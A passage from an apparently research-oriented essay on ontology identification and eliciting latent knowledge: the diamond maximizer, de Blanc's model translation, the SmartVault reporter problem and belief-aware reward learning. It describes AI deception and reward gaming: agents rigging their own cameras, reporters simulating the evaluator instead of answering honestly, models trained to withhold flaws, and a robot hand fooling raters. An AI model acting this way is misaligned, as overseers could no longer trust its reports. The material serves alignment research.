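Periodic refitting lets the encoder change and updates whatever reads from it. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* alternates between training an encoder against a frozen copy and refitting its prediction model to the new encodings. To refit a reward, the overseer would relabel some observations and use them to find a new w. The labels can be cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a reward probe on a frozen judge model with 450 answers, and labeling these and 50 more cost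 about $2.43.

Refitting is easiest after a pure rotation, because the old observations and their labels are enough to recover the right w. They may not be enough once the encoder represents a new feature. If that feature never varied in the old examples, they leave w ambiguous, just as CoinRun's training levels left the goal ambiguous. The overseer then has to label some of the new states too.

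## The diamond maximizer: keeping a goal when the agent's model changes

When an encoder drifts, the overseer can label some new states and refit the reward. A programmer who writes a goal directly into an agent's world model may not be there to do the same when the model changes. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model contains everyday objects, and its goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every state the model can describe. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so the robot crashes when the new model supplies particles instead.

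Dai took the term "ontological crisis" for this kind of failure from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The ontology identification problem is how to prevent such a crisis by linking a goal to the agent's world model when nobody knows what that model will eventually look like. In the notation of the first section, the old model contains the programmer's features l and the new one contains the agent's features s. The agent needs a translation from s to l and must find it without an overseer's scores.

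### Why diamond?

The standard example is a program that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It comes from Arbital, a reference site founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. People can agree on this count even if they disagree about what makes a life go well, so the complexity of human values can't explain the program's failure.

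The simplest version of the example removes other difficulties too. The program has unlimited computing power, runs on a computer that the rest of the world cannot affect, and never meets another agent like itself. It still faces the ontology identification problem because the programmers may be wrong about what carbon is ultimately made of. Even if they are right, they may not know how to find carbon in a model the program built itself.

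### Definitions that fail

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of sensory inputs, which remain the same kind of thing however the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this. It considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs, and acts to maximize one of those inputs, the reward. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why AIXI cannot easily be given diamonds as a goal instead. One of its candidate programs might contain a perfect simulation of the world, but only the program's output, such as a prediction of what the webcam will send, has a known format. The programmers could ask for pictures of diamonds, but AIXI could then take over its own webcam and show itself pictures. This is a failure of fidelity, as with the dust-collecting robot.

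The programmers could instead fix the format of the agent's hypotheses. In Arbital's example, the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they build an agent whose every hypothesis is a universe of atoms. Carbon is type 6, and each atom has a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms, and it can do this in any universe the agent can consider.

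Our universe is not made of indivisible atoms, but the agent can only consider universes that are. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, it cannot conclude that carbon atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do in ours. As Arbital points out, an agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that does not care what happens in them.

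Defining diamond in terms of today's physics would only help if that physics is final, and physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century. A realistic agent would probably run into the problem well before it discovered any new physics. It would reason about an aeroplane using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, rather than tracking every atom. It could lose the old definition just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds, without learning anything new about what they are.

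Arbital also considers ways for the agent to find diamond again in each new model.

| Proposal | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Readable hypotheses | allow only models written in a causal language with explicit categories, one of which should be diamond | the best model in that language may just simulate some other, unreadable program |
| Matching a description | search each model for things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron | the programmers must guess how the model will represent atoms |
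| Causes of pictures | define diamonds as whatever caused a set of labelled pictures | several causes may fit, and a powerful outside agent could manipulate which one seems likeliest |
| Asking the programmers | have the agent ask whenever it is unsure | the agent may no longer be able to identify a programmer in its model |

The last difficulty seems the least serious. A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the agent can relearn what a programmer is under the new physics, using the same method it used the first time. The commenter adds that the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, because it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and specify which part is diamond. This is a good objection to hand-coded definitions. An agent that learned its concepts from examples could try to relearn them, although a translation learned from human answers can fail in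 other ways, as the SmartVault example will show.

Relearning also leaves borderline cases. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. *Diamond maximizer* counts it as carbon because it defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons, but programmers who had never heard of protons could not have written that definition. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who knows every fact about a chimpanzee's brain still has to decide how much those facts matter, so rewriting a goal in terms of smaller parts can require a new value judgement.

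### De Blanc's translation

In 2011, de Blanc proposed a formula for carrying a utility function into a new model, for small models. Arbital's later statement that nobody has even a candidate formula is therefore too pessimistic.

In his models, as in Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, the agent is in one of a finite number of states but cannot see directly which one. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, with one column for each starting state. Each column of another matrix, A, gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in one state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models use the same actions and readings.

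The agent's utility function U applies to old states. De Blanc's idea is to find a map φ from new states to old ones and use the composite U∘φ, which first translates a new state and then looks up its utility. The map may be uncertain, in which case it gives a probability φ(y|x) for each old state y, and the utility of the new state x is an average:

(U∘φ)(x) = Σ φ(y|x) U(y), summed over all old states y.

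Armstrong's account of splintering uses the same construction, R(q(x)), but takes q as given, while de Blanc gives a procedure for finding φ. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match models with identical structure exactly, and models with nearly identical structure almost exactly.

The procedure also uses a second map, ψ, from old states to new. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, the agent translates its current state into the old model with φ, applies the action there, and translates the result back with ψ. In matrix form this is ψT₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. The readings should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁.

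De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution and q is the approximation, then

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero when the two are the same, and it grows as q gives less probability to things that happen under p. If p says that something is certain and q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If q gives it no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent then chooses φ and ψ to minimize

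Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

The first two terms measure how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the sensor terms, which gives matrices of the wrong size, so the version here follows de Blanc's verbal description.

### Four squares become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent is in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for old square 4 and 0 for the others. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

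De Blanc used hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. Different runs got stuck at different solutions, so he took the best of ten:

| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
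| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The goal carries over as most people would want. The agent still heads for the right end, which is now square 5.

The middle of the corridor translates less well. Suppose the agent moves right from new square 3 to new square 4. In the old model, it starts on square 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so the move takes it to square 3 or 4. The map ψ sends old square 4 to new square 5, and old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715. The simulation therefore gives new square 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or 0.36, and wrongly makes square 5 the most likely result. De Blanc writes that translating from the new model to the old and back nearly recovers the original information, but by his own figures the middle square comes back as itself only 27.6% of the time.

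The goal carries over to the new model because it concerns a square the agent can recognise by sight. If the goal had been to stand on old square 3, the new utilities would be 1 for square 4 and about 0.5 for square 3. The programmer might have meant the square next to the right end, which is now square 4, or the third square from the left, which is still square 3. De Blanc's method gives a result closer to the first reading, but nothing in the old model shows that the programmer meant it.

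Colthurst (2013) doubts that an agent would usually need to compute φ, because the evidence for a new model tends to include a map between the old model and the new one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. In the corridor, the agent could walk from one end to the other, find that it takes four moves instead of three, and so learn both that there is an extra square and which square is now the right end. Colthurst seems right about many ordinary discoveries, and not having to compute φ would save a lot of computation. Colthurst's more serious objection is that U∘φ has the right mathematical form but may not be the utility function the agent wants.

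### Testing the map

The simplest problem is that two maps between models can tie for best. Suppose a sealed box contains either a diamond or a piece of glass, no action can open it, and the two cases look the same from outside. U is 1 for the diamond and 0 for the glass. If the agent's "new" model is an exact copy of the old one, matching diamond to diamond and glass to glass makes de Blanc's sum zero, but so does matching diamond to glass and glass to diamond, which reverses the goal.

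This tie follows from de Blanc's requirement that names should not matter. A record of how the agent built the new model, of the kind Colthurst has in mind, could break it, and so could an action that told the cases apart, such as a scratch test. But an agent that relies on structure alone cannot keep a goal about something that does not affect its readings, just as the party robot could not serve guests by age when it could not see their ages.

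Even when there is no tie, the agent's sensors may determine the answer to a question that should depend on the programmer's values. Suppose the old model has two kinds of atom, carbon with mass 12 and nitrogen with mass 14, and the new model adds carbon-14. Suppose also that no atom changes into another. An agent with only a scale would match carbon-14 to nitrogen, while an agent with only a chemical test would match it to carbon.

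| New state | Mass | Bonds like | Translation with the scale | Translation with the chemical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon-12 | 12 | carbon | carbon | carbon |
| carbon-14 | 14 | carbon | nitrogen | carbon |
| nitrogen-14 | 14 | nitrogen | nitrogen | nitrogen |

If the agent with the scale calls carbon-14 "carbon", its old model predicts a reading of 12 where the new model predicts 14, so the divergence is infinite. Calling it "nitrogen" gives a total of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, because the old model cannot distinguish carbon-14 from nitrogen-14. The agent with the chemical test gets the same total by calling carbon-14 "carbon". The two agents began with the same goal but would now disagree about whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

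An agent with both instruments would find that carbon-14 weighs 14 and bonds like carbon. Every mixture of old states gives that combination of readings a probability of zero, so the sum is infinite for every φ and the method cannot choose one. This is a serious weakness, because agents often adopt a new model to explain readings that the old one ruled out. A programmer could keep the sum finite by giving every reading at least a small probability in both models, but how φ maps carbon-14 to old states would then depend largely on which instrument was less reliable according to the old model.

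In the cases so far, each old concept has had at least one reasonable counterpart in the new model. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that "ontology identification" covers several problems that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest arise when the new model is a more detailed version of the old one and a "bridge law" connects them, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. The hardest involve goals whose object does not exist, such as finding a sister who turns out not to be real.

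De Blanc's map φ cannot return "none of these", because the probabilities it assigns to the old states must add up to 1 for each new state. Suppose the old model puts the sister in one of two rooms, and the new model contains the same rooms but no sister. The best φ assigns a probability of one half to her being in each room. If the goal is to be in the same room as the sister, every new state has a utility of 0.5, and the agent has no reason to go anywhere. That is harmless, but the agent never finds out that its goal rests on a mistake.

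Other concepts have too many counterparts in the new model. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes a hypothetical AI whose programmer thinks in Newtonian terms and has it give moral weight only to people who exist now. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening "now". For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, a difference of 12 kilometres per second shifts "now" by a century. Two copies of the AI moving at different speeds could therefore agree on every fact but disagree about whether a person in that galaxy counts yet.

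The AI could use its own frame of reference, use a standard one, or count only people whose births it could in principle have observed. De Blanc's method doesn't cover continuous models like these, and extending it probably wouldn't settle which option to choose. Newtonian physics is about equally accurate in frames that differ by only 12 kilometres per second, so mutual simulation gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other. As Bayesian Investor points out, an AI could instead consider what the programmer was trying to achieve with the rule, but neither model contains that information.

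De Blanc calls his proposal ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or actions change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the models have internal structure that a plain list of states does not capture. His method looks for the best available map between the models but does not guarantee that a good one exists. Such a guarantee requires conditions like those in the later section on natural latents.

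### Do people already solve this?

A common reply is that natural agents keep their goals through large changes in their world models. People who learn that dogs are made of atoms still love their dogs, and one reader answered Dai that learning the same about apples had not made them any harder to eat. Human brains are finite, and nobody gave them a utility function defined over the basic units of physics, so there must be a workable way for a mind to care about particular things in the world. De Blanc suggests studying how people do it.

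The reply is a good argument that the diamond maximizer doesn't prove stable goals are impossible. But Dai questions whether people have gone through the change that crashed the robot. As far as he can tell, they keep their everyday model of themselves, other people and objects, and turn to physics only when it helps with a particular prediction. Someone who wants to relieve a friend's pain has never had to work out which movements of particles are pain. Dai calls this arrangement clever, and it suggests a practical design in which an agent keeps the old model for its goals and uses the new one to improve its predictions.

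It works as long as the old categories still fit. Dai doubts they would fit in a future where people had vast numbers of copies of themselves, or merged into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals. Arbital suggests that a person who despairs on learning that the universe is only atoms may already be having an ontological crisis, because they can no longer find love or other people in their picture of what is real.

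Keeping a goal is also different from keeping the goal that someone else intended. People who love dogs developed that attachment over their own lives, and it doesn't have to match a programmer's specification. If their idea of what counts as a dog shifts a little as they learn more biology, they can simply care about dogs under the new idea. A diamond maximizer whose idea of carbon shifted in the same way might pursue its goal just as steadily and still fill the universe with something its programmers would not call diamond.

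## The SmartVault: asking a predictor what it knows

Programmers who cannot write a translation by hand could try to train one on people's answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this approach with another diamond, which only has to stay where it is in a SmartVault. This is a building with so many sensors and machines that its owner cannot operate them, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program chooses the actions whose predicted video should get the best rating.

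The search might choose actions that replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect and earn a high rating, so fidelity would fail. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than a capable system can find ways around them.

The predictor may contain the missing information. If it correctly predicts what a rigged camera will show, its internal state must reflect the rigging somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to give the answers that the predictor's information supports. They limit the problem to plain questions with clear answers,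 which leaves out borderline cases like the carbon-14 diamond.

### Two reporters with the same score

In the notation of the first section, s is the predictor's internal state and l is the owner's description of the vault. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks only in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". A direct translator is a reporter that computes t(s) = l. It would search the points for the diamond and return whichever of the owner's three locations contains it.

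A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video, v(s). Its answer is h(v(s)), where h stands for the person's reasoning, so it ignores anything in s that the video doesn't show.

| Case | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
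| A robber takes it in full view | yes | no | no |
| A robber takes it behind a fake screen, which rips on camera | yes | no | no |
| A robber takes it behind a flawless fake screen | no | no | yes |

The training set can include the first three cases, and both reporters answer them correctly. They differ only in the fourth, which people would label wrongly. Adding it to the training set would make training favor the human simulator. If one labelled case in a hundred contained a theft that nobody had noticed, the human simulator would match every label and the direct translator would match only 99% of them.

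Like the reporter, the CoinRun agent learned from examples that fitted two concepts, but it lost reward when the coin moved. If the owner kept marking the reporter's answers after a theft the owner could not detect, the human simulator would keep its perfect score, while the direct translator would lose points. So the human simulator generalises well, in the sense defined in the first section, but fails on fidelity.

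One way to get better labels is to ask someone who knows more than the viewer. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. A trusted operator stages a theft using weakness 9, while a viewer checks for 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator can label the case correctly, but a reporter that simulates this viewer will get it wrong. A reporter that simulates a more careful viewer, who checks for all 100, will get it right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

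### Why simplicity can favour the wrong reporter

Since the labels cannot distinguish the two reporters, training would need another way to favor the direct translator. Selecting for simplicity looks promising because a direct translator has to locate only a few human concepts in the predictor, whereas a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world.

The size of the human simulator depends only on the human model, while the direct translator can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translation is short. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translator needs more steps to identify people. Suppose a human simulator takes 10 million bits to specify and each layer of physics adds 3 million bits to the translator. The translator is shorter for up to three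 layers, but with four it needs 12 million bits, and a preference for simplicity selects the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real predictor to reason from raw physics. They worry more about messy internal concepts that are neither more detailed nor more abstract than human ones. Their argument shows that the correct translation could be the more complicated option, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

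They are more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while a human simulator has to reason about the video from the beginning. This advantage could disappear if the training cases are easy to reason about. The simulator would then take a roughly fixed amount of time, and with a large enough predictor, translation would again take longer than simulation.

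One refinement favours reporters that answer from an early stage of the predictor's computation, before it has predicted the video. The counterexample is a robber who rigs the camera perfectly and only afterwards decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can infer that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be safe. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as the predictor can infer either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will believe it is, and this answer is wrong if the robber steals the diamond.

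### Two remedies from the ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the problem, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples published so far, and the Center then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

One winning idea was to require the reporter to be continuous, so that its answers change little when the world changes little. Suppose a robber repeatedly tries to raise a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long on each later attempt. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about 0.002 seconds, fast enough to happen between two frames. A human simulator says the diamond is gone in attempts one to nine but safe in attempt ten, while a direct translator gives the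 same answer every time. A penalty on sudden changes should therefore favour the direct translator.

Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult. The obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's internal states, but this could be misleading if the predictor stores its beliefs in something like sentences. Inserting "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning. A direct translator would have to change its answer abruptly in response to this small edit, so the penalty could favour a human simulator instead.

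Another winning proposal was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and a reporter for each. Direct translation may be the simplest strategy for the first reporter. Training then favours small changes from one reporter to the next, in the hope that updating an honest reporter will always take a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. It illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A predictor might start by tracking every cell, then add a model that tracks "gliders", which are patterns that move across the grid. The glider model might contribute 1% of each prediction, then 2%, and so on. The predictions change gradually, but the direct translator needs a complete set of rules for gliders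 as soon as it has to translate the new part. If those rules are complicated enough, it is simpler to add a human simulator for that part. The reporter then translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a person for the rest.

The Center rejects a method if it can describe one plausible situation in which the method fails. This standard is reasonable for a guarantee, but it leaves open whether either remedy would work on the predictors people actually build. The series of reporters seems especially worth trying, since developers could look for sudden jumps in the complexity of the translation.

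### Honesty and the impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the problem precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a set of variables with causes and effects, and give the agent its own model of those variables. The agent makes some observations, o, and answers a question about a variable Y. Its answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

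where Pr_A is the probability in the agent's own model. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. A truthful answer is one that matches the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy gives an honest but untruthful decision when the linesmen make a mistake.

The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, whose policies are optimal for every distribution in a given set. The evaluator scores an answer by comparing it with the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives that guess is an evaluation simulator, or a human simulator if the evaluator is a person.

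| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 | Two goals have the same optimal policies in training. In some new situation, pursuing the second goal does very badly on the first. Training may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. | Training may produce an agent that competently pursues the second goal in the new situation. |
| Theorem 5.1 | The evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. The agent's answers affect only its score, and the best policy varies between distributions. | In almost all such environments, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. |
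| Theorem 5.2 | The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training has no preference among agents that are optimal on the training distributions. | Training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. |

Theorem 5.1 depends on the mistakes being predictable. Suppose an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. If 50 pieces out of 1,000 contain a subtle bug that the engineer always misses, an agent that recognises the bug scores 950 by being honest and 1,000 by giving the engineer's answer. If the engineer instead mislabels 50 pieces at random, honest answers still score 950, and no other policy can be expected to do better.

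The theorem also requires the agent to be capable well beyond the training data. Otherwise the agent might miss the bug too and give the engineer's wrong answer, which would be honest by the paper's definition. Friedl and colleagues rule this out with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent close to optimal under every relevant shift must have a nearly correct model of the environment.

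In Theorem 5.2, every training label is correct, so "give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" have the same optimal policies. By Lemma 1, training *may* then produce the evaluation simulator, provided it does not favor either goal. This is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. Penalties on complexity, computation time or discontinuity are attempts to make training favor one goal, so the theorem does not rule them out. It does show that some such preference is needed, because correct labels alone give no guarantee.

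These results concern an easier problem than the SmartVault. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same set of variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them, so there is no mismatch of ontologies. In their theorems, training can go wrong even when the agent has a variable for exactly what the developers are asking about.

Without shared variables, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. Pr_A(Y = y | o) has a value only if the agent's model contains Y. If the model contains only fields, somebody has to specify which arrangements of the fields count as "the diamond is in the vault" before the definition applies, and the honest answer can depend on that choice. In the previous section, an agent with a scale and an agent with a chemical test could honestly disagree about whether a carbon-14 stone was a diamond.

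### The objection from cheap interpretations

Relying on translation raises a more basic objection. Even if training could guarantee that the reporter never simulates a person and always reads its answers from the predictor's state using a fixed dictionary, that dictionary might make the teacher's answers come out true without matching what the predictor represents. *ELK Thought Dump* therefore treats the assignment of meaning as the central problem.

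Logic has a similar problem. A model of a set of sentences assigns things to their words so that all the sentences are true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of first-order sentences has a model, but it may not be the one the speaker had in mind. In the reporter's case, suppose the predictor has 1,000 distinguishable internal states and people have labelled 900 of them "diamond there" or "diamond gone". A dictionary that fits all the labels can give either answer for each of the other 100 states, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ such dictionaries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

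In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version of this point. They study causal abstraction, a standard test of whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm. A researcher maps the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables, changes part of that state, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any network can pass the test for any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) summarises these assumptions roughly as follows: the network gives the right outputs, it is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and its layers lose almost no information.

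Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. In one task, a language model has to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task. In a separate task about whether pairs of objects match, maps for random networks reached over 80%. A reporter with enough freedom could therefore appear to find knowledge in a network that has none.

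The usual reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. The same experiments support this to some extent. The maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as the language models were trained, which suggests that training creates structure a simple map can capture. But according to the SmartVault argument, the correct translation might itself be complicated. A strict limit on complexity could then exclude it along with the spurious interpretations, while a loose limit would admit both. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the limit.

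Another reply is to test the dictionary by intervention. One ELK prize proposal was to change the predictor's state until the reporter's answer about the diamond changed, rerun the rest of the prediction, and check whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. For example, if the reporter now says the diamond is gone, it should also say that a visitor to the vault would find an empty pedestal. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that treats the altered state as a coded description of the change, then simulates how a person would reason about it. Sutter and colleagues' result also weakens this reply, because their maps passed a test based on interventions.

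Evidence about how the predictor developed may be more promising. Interpretability researchers could label individual parts of the network, starting early in training when it is simpler, and follow each concept as the network grows. This would provide the kind of record that Colthurst expects to connect an old world model to a new one. A dictionary would then have to fit the history of each part as well as the teacher's answers. The method is limited by how well the researchers understand the parts, and any systematic errors they made would carry over into the labels.

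Christiano and colleagues suggest that the true correspondence might "click into place" once found, much as a correct decipherment makes sense of many texts at once. This is plausible. Most incorrect correspondences are very complicated, so their number alone doesn't show that training would produce one. But a training method needs a way to score how well a correspondence fits, and Christiano and colleagues don't have one that works for every predictor.

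### Do current reporters read the model or the text?

Several methods already train or prompt one language model to describe the internal activations of another. The describing model, called a verbaliser, is similar to a reporter. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests whether two such methods reveal anything that the input text does not.

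The questions covered six categories of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser and gives it activations from every word of the text. Patchscopes uses an activation from a single position and needs no training when both models are the same. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model only the text and the question.

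| Method | Input | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | activations from the whole text | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | activation from one position | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better on average than the model that saw only the text. In another test, the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then asked an ordinary copy of Llama to answer from the reconstruction. It again averaged 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore succeed on these questions by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. This would resemble a human simulator, which answers as a person would after watching the video.

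Li and colleagues then gave the two models different knowledge. When the verbaliser had knowledge that the other model lacked, it often answered from that knowledge, even though the question was about the other model. These results show that high accuracy on the older tests is poor evidence that verbalisers convey hidden knowledge, though they do not rule out that verbalisers sometimes do. A useful test needs cases where the text, the verbaliser and the model under study would each lead to a different answer.

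Translation between different models was much harder. When Ministral verbalised activations from Llama's fifteenth layer, LIT averaged about 0.08, compared with 0.61 when Llama verbalised its own activations from the same layer. This shows that a verbaliser that works well within one model may need a far better translation to work across two. The low score may partly reflect the training method, and it doesn't establish that the two models have different concepts.

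The models in these tests had no reason to hide anything. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, 2026) gives researchers a harder test by training models to withhold security flaws only when they judge the overseer does not know the answer.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to overcome the limits of any single evaluator. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, tells the model which level applies, and then asks for behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea during its prize. It worried that a model could learn how evaluators at each level in the training data make their judgements, and then behave badly when asked about a level absent from that data.

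The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a different approach to the vault, which is to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to. Normally, the predicted video shows a diamond because the predictor represents a diamond in front of a working camera. With a fake screen, the video is the same but has a different cause inside the predictor. If a program could detect that difference, the owner could reject the plan without fully translating the predictor's concepts. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists such a detector as an optional part of the Center's wider programme, for checking that outputs look good "for the right reasons". The detector would also have to tell a fake screen from an unfamiliar but harmless cause, such as a new camera.

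## Reading human feedback through a model of what the human believes

The SmartVault's owner rated videos that could be fake, and the remedies tried to get better information out of the predictor. A designer could instead accept that appearances will sometimes fool people, and allow for this when interpreting their ratings.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contains an early example. People watched pairs of video clips of simulated robots and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the robots trained on its rewards. One robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices. But a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to grasp it.

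People thought they were watching a grasp. Their choices would have been good evidence that they wanted the hand where it was only if they had known its position. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out what a program could learn from the same choices if it had a model of what people believed when they gave the feedback.

### Values applied to beliefs

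Let ξ be a complete course of events, such as everything the hand and a ball do during one clip. Lang and Forré describe ξ with a list of numbers, λ(ξ), that gives the strength of each feature that matters to the person, and they call λ the person's ontology. In the notation of the first section, λ(ξ) is the overseer's l for a whole sequence of world states, as the person would record it if they saw everything.

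The person sees only an observation o, such as the video, and forms a belief about the same features, ε(o). Their values are a list of weights R, with one weight for each feature. The true value of what happened is

G(ξ) = R · λ(ξ),

while the score the person gives is

R · ε(o).

The same R appears in both formulas, so a program that has ε can use the scores to learn about R and then apply R to what really happened.

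In an example with two features, "grasped" and "in front", the person gives 10 points for grasping the ball and nothing for a hand that is only in front of it.

| What happens | True features λ(ξ) | Believed features ε(o) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| The hand hovers in front of the ball | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |

The unknown weights are a and b. A program that assumes the person saw what happened would read the second row as b = 10 and teach the hand to hover. A program with the belief model gets the same equation from both rows, 1 × a + 0 × b = 10, so it learns that a = 10 and nothing about b.

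This helps but doesn't solve the problem. The program no longer has evidence that hovering is good, but it still has no evidence that hovering is worthless. The weights (10, 0) and (10, 1,000) both fit every score, and an agent trained on the second pair would favor hovering even more strongly than before.

The example also depends on people giving scores rather than comparing clips. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so if every clip produced the belief (1, 0), people would choose between clips at random, and we could not infer even a from their choices.

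### Ambiguity and completeness

Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves open the ambiguity. To find it, take every change R′ to the weights that would leave all the scores as they are, which means that

R′ · ε(o) = 0 for every observation o.

The ambiguity is the set of changes R′ · λ(ξ) that these R′ would make to the true values. In the example, R′ can be (0, c) for any number c, so the value of grasping is certain, but hovering could have any value.

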